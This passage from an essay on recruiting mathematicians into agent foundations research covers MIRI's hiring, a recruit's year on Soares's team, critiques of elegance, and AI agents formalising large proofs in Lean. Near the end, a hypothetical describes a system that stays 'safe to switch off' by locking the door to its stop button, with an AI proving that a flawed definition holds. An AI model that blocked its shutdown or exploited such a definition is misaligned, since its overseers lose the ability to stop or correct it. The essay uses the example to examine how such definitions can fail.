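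Scott Garrabrant later advised them to learn enough mathematics to understand all fixed point theorems. These theorems give conditions under which a process must leave something unchanged. Suppose bank customers panic when they hear a forecast that their bank might fail, so that announcing a probability p of failure makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.5p. Announcing 20% makes the true probability 30%. Only a forecast of 40% matches the true probability, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. An agent that reasons about a world containing itself needs beliefs of this kind, and Christiano's group used a fixed point theorem to prove that the beliefs it described exist.

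Soares did not use the guide to argue for MIRI's choice of topics. A mathematician could work on these problems as puzzles without having any opinion about Shannon, and someone with no connections could get noticed by solving one.

### The appeal of 2018

By 2018 MIRI was using the history of science to recruit. Nate Soares and other MIRI staff believed that MIRI would be at the centre of "one of those rare scientifically exciting points in history", when people could clear up centuries-old confusions. They thought such advances often come from small communities, as with Faraday and Maxwell, so each recruit might matter a great deal. One problem they offered was whether there is a loophole-free way to put an upper limit on the amount of optimisation inside an optimiser, which has the same form as Shannon's question about capacity.

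They also admitted that they had previously only known how to speed up their research with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", and that they had required new staff to share their research taste extremely closely. Their new software-based programme could also use engineers, who needed to be as capable as a very good Google programmer but did not need a doctorate, research experience or "a 1-in-a-million test score".

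In the summer of 2018 MIRI took only six interns and 30 summer fellows. Shlegeris describes the search for engineers in *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. He taught at workshops on AI risk, interviewed applicants and managed grants that let people study machine learning for three months. He also spent five days driving along the US East Coast to meet readers of the blog *Slate Star Codex*.

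MIRI's decision to keep most results private made recruiting harder. Soares and his colleagues expected more trouble attracting and judging new researchers. Secrecy also removed part of the analogy's appeal, since Turing and Shannon became founders by publishing. MIRI was already hiring less by June 2022, before its final turn towards policy.

### A year as a recruit

Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, full time until March and a quarter of his time after that. In a written conversation, *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), he said he joined because he was impressed by a colleague, Vivek Hebbar, and was betting on an unlikely but very large success. He thought everyone who studied cognition might be doing it wrong, and that a small team could do it properly and get a good part of the way to an aligned AI.

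The team began with three people, and three more joined later. Soares advised them for about four hours a day, one week in every six. They first studied how an AI's abilities might suddenly outgrow whatever had kept it aligned, then moved on to idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. For most of the year they would examine a problem for a few days or months, then drop it as intractable or irrelevant.

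Soares's method was to find two intuitions that conflict, then work through concrete cases and theorems until the conflict disappears. Kwa's example comes from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where researchers were trying to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Theorems implied that goals can't be inferred from behaviour alone. A chess player who loses might want to win and be playing badly, or might want to lose and be good at losing. Yet people usually guess one another's goals without much trouble. According to Kwa, the Berkeley researchers soon moved on to ordinary theory and experiments, and his own team never got that far. He felt able to work on a conflict once he had one, but he didn't understand how Soares came up with good ones.

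Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" with what the team produced. The project had too few concrete problems, so the team could rarely tell whether it was making progress. He attributed this to the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and the difficulty of communicating with him. One member had a master's degree in physics, and none of the others had more than a year and a half of research experience. Soares also withheld most of his detailed ideas in case they helped people build more powerful AI. Kwa wished someone had "spoon-fed" the team computer science problems, though he recognized that this would have defeated the purpose. He went looking for work with faster feedback, in interpretability and in methods for controlling AI systems that people can't trust.

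His teammates partly disagreed. Jeremy Gillen said he had learned more in those months than at any other time in his life, although he too said the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. He found Kwa's complaint odd, because turning a vague confusion into a concrete problem was the skill they were there to learn.

In one example Gillen gave, he wanted a simple model of an agent that could improve its picture of the world without changing the meaning of its goal. He built the model around a network of linked variables, so the agent could replace part of the picture with a more detailed version and leave the variable in its goal alone. Another member, Peter Barnett, noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. To do that, it had to predict its own future planning, which led them to some of the questions behind logical induction. Gillen hadn't discovered anything new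 to the field, but he now understood why others had done the earlier work.

Hebbar was still pursuing a direction he had found in June. Barnett was disappointed with the results, but thought that if MIRI's picture of alignment is correct, this may be almost the only kind of technical research that helps.

Kwa's team was too junior to show what experienced mathematicians would have achieved, but its trouble finding a question suggests that the comparison with famous founders leaves out a difference. The team had to find its question first, whereas Turing started from the decision problem, which was already precise, and Shannon worked among engineers who knew exactly which lines were noisy.

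### Larger ambitions and narrower problems

Alex Altair ended *Agent foundations* in 2025 with a section headed "We need a lot of help". He hoped the field would have as many people as nuclear physics or cosmology, which would mean thousands, far more than the small community Soares had in mind. Altair's own research group, Dovetail, is small. The ILIAD conferences, which began in Berkeley in 2024, reach a wider group. Their organisers planned the first for more than 100 people and included neighbouring subjects such as singular learning theory, which applies algebraic geometry to neural networks.

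Nuclear physics is an awkward model for this kind of growth. It became a large field after physicists had found the nucleus, the neutron and fission, and by then newcomers had plenty to measure and calculate. If agent foundations mainly lacks good questions, more researchers will help only to the extent that they can find them.

One commenter on Altair's post doubted that there was a new field to found. They thought the study of thinking already exists, and includes Turing on computation, Gödel on logic, Darwin on evolution and Pascal on probability. They expected it to grow by adding branches, not to be completed by one final theory. Richard Ngo broadly agreed, though he would call it the study of intelligent agency and add game theory. A mathematician who accepts this view can still do useful work, but can't expect to found the field as Shannon founded information theory.

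The British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and grants of up to £1 million. The project recruits complexity theorists, game theorists, learning theorists and others by listing problems they could work on within their own subjects, so applicants don't have to believe that agency has a founding theory. The lists also spare them the difficulty Kwa's team had in finding a question. But recruits then depend on whoever wrote the list, and if it describes safety badly, a complexity theorist could prove an excellent theorem about the wrong problem. *Math for AI safety* asks its recruits to supply the definitions too.

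### A taste for elegance

The anonymous critic of *Agent foundations* thought appeals like Altair's draw in people with the wrong instincts. The critic argued that mathematics is seductive to people who are good at it because a proof feels certain even when its assumptions don't fit the problem. The critic thought people outside academic mathematics were especially likely to be misled by famous stories about elegance leading to truth.

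In a favourite story, Einstein was asked what he would have done if the eclipse observations of 1919 had contradicted general relativity, and he replied that he would have felt sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. The critic objected that this is one memorable story and that most science does not work this way. Quantum field theory, for example, makes some of the most accurate predictions in physics, but physicists have to cancel infinities to get them, in a way the critic calls inelegant and mathematically dubious.

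The critic also cited John Wentworth as an example of the danger. Wentworth had written that theory moving faster than practice was a potential warning sign. He later tried and failed to turn his theory into a practical product, and the critic saw little sign that this worried him. One failed product is weak evidence against a theory, but researchers who rarely test their ideas get little evidence of this kind.

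If the critic is right about who falls for these stories, the analogy may be least persuasive to the experienced mathematicians it is meant to recruit, because they have seen many beautiful structures that describe nothing outside mathematics.

A recruiter could reply that people starting a theory have little but taste to guide them, because they have to choose which of many vague ideas to work out before there are any results to compare. Hebbar said he was comfortable with an open-ended problem as long as it had an intuitive "spirit", even if nobody could state it formally yet. He added that such a problem may depend on an intuition that one person has and can't pass on to another. A recruiter who insisted on well-defined problems and quick tests would turn away people with such intuitions, who may be the only ones able to start the theory.

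That is a good reason to hire some people, but not everyone, for their taste for elegance. Crick, Griffith and Orgel all liked neat solutions, and it took experimenters to show that their proposed genetic code was wrong. MIRI's old demand for a very close fit would have made it less likely to hire people who think like those experimenters. Altair says that AI safety needs many kinds of researchers, including those who experiment on existing models. The taste for elegance would do less harm if the people who have it and the experimenters regularly read one another's work.

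### When machines write the proofs

In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky gave several reasons to hope that formal methods could handle something as complicated as AI. One was that human mathematicians did much larger and more interesting work than automated theorem provers. In 2026, AI agents carried out some of the largest proof-writing projects anyone has attempted.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days rewriting the theorem's proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They produced 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The only mathematical help people gave was to occasionally tell the agents which part to finish next. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year grant of £1 million to do the same job. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand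 says Claude did it*, he compiled the code and ran the standard checks himself.

In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a still larger project. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, and about 100 mathematicians had written some 15,000 pages to prove that the known list of them is complete. Agents formalized this proof in 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days, working from an initial blueprint. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematics. The formal proof had to depart from the published record in 34 noteworthy places, and the work also produced a new result in group theory.

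A recruit whose main strength is carrying out long and difficult proofs therefore has less to offer than in 2013. But people had defined the finite simple groups and stated Fermat's theorem long before these agents began. In Anthropic's case, a program could confirm that the agents had proved the right statement by comparing it with the one in Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics, but Mathlib has no agreed statement of what it means for an AI to accept correction.

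Suppose a researcher defines a system as safe to switch off if it stops whenever someone presses its stop button. A system that locks the door so that nobody can reach the button meets this definition, because the button is never pressed. If an AI designed such a system and proved that it met the definition, Lean would accept the proof, since the logic is correct even though the definition is bad.

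AI systems already do some work on definitions. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (Han, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, a system that a team led from Tsinghua University used to formalise four major theorems on the way to the same classification. Han explains that AI usually receives a problem with its definitions and tools ready, while FormaTheoria starts from the original papers. It resolved a conflict between the definitions in two classic texts and passed doubtful cases to people. Anthropic's agents also wrote many of the definitions they needed. But both projects had an existing literature that showed what the terms meant, and a known theorem that the definitions had to support. Anthropic notes that recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis went further and produced new mathematics, but Bernhard Riemann had already stated that problem exactly in 1859.

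Agent foundations researchers had noticed the same gap by March 2026. In the online discussion *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, someone asked whether AI could search for new insights as well as prove theorems. A colleague of David Lorell, Wentworth's co-author on natural latents, answered that Lorell tried to pass work to language models about once a day. The colleague said they were best at finding known facts and occasionally combined a few into a conceptually simple but technically dense proof. For anything new they were "almost always useless", because they produced relevant-sounding words that made no sense together. A later reply said that newer models were definitely better at what the old ones already did fairly well, but did not yet judge them on the rest.

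People are nonetheless using AI to develop theory. Ngo mentored the work behind *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), which studies games where a person's present and future selves can work against each other. Its author developed the mathematics with substantial AI assistance, but a person chose what to model.

That division of labour could make definitions easier to choose. If a definition has to be judged by its implications, as Shannon's was, someone must first work them out, which has often taken years. Someone with a candidate definition of a goal could now ask an AI for its consequences, and for the strangest system that satisfies it. In the stop-button example, the AI might find the locked door the same afternoon. Kwa's team lacked this kind of feedback for most of a year. A person would still have to recognise that the locked door is a problem, and in less obvious cases that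 person would need to know a lot about how real systems behave. This makes Steinhardt's doubt about mathematicians stronger than it was in 2013.

MIRI also wanted its research to make people less confused, and a proof that nobody reads can't do that. Buzzard says Anthropic's code "adds nothing" to the mathematics of Fermat's theorem. Mathlib's maintainers have about 3,000 proposed additions waiting and do not accept reviews by AI, so the library is short of people to read them. Buzzard's remaining work includes writing a document in which people can explore the modern proof. If machines produced a theory of agency in 13 million lines, AI developers could rely on its theorems, but somebody would have to condense it before they could use it in their own thinking, as Maxwell condensed Faraday's work.
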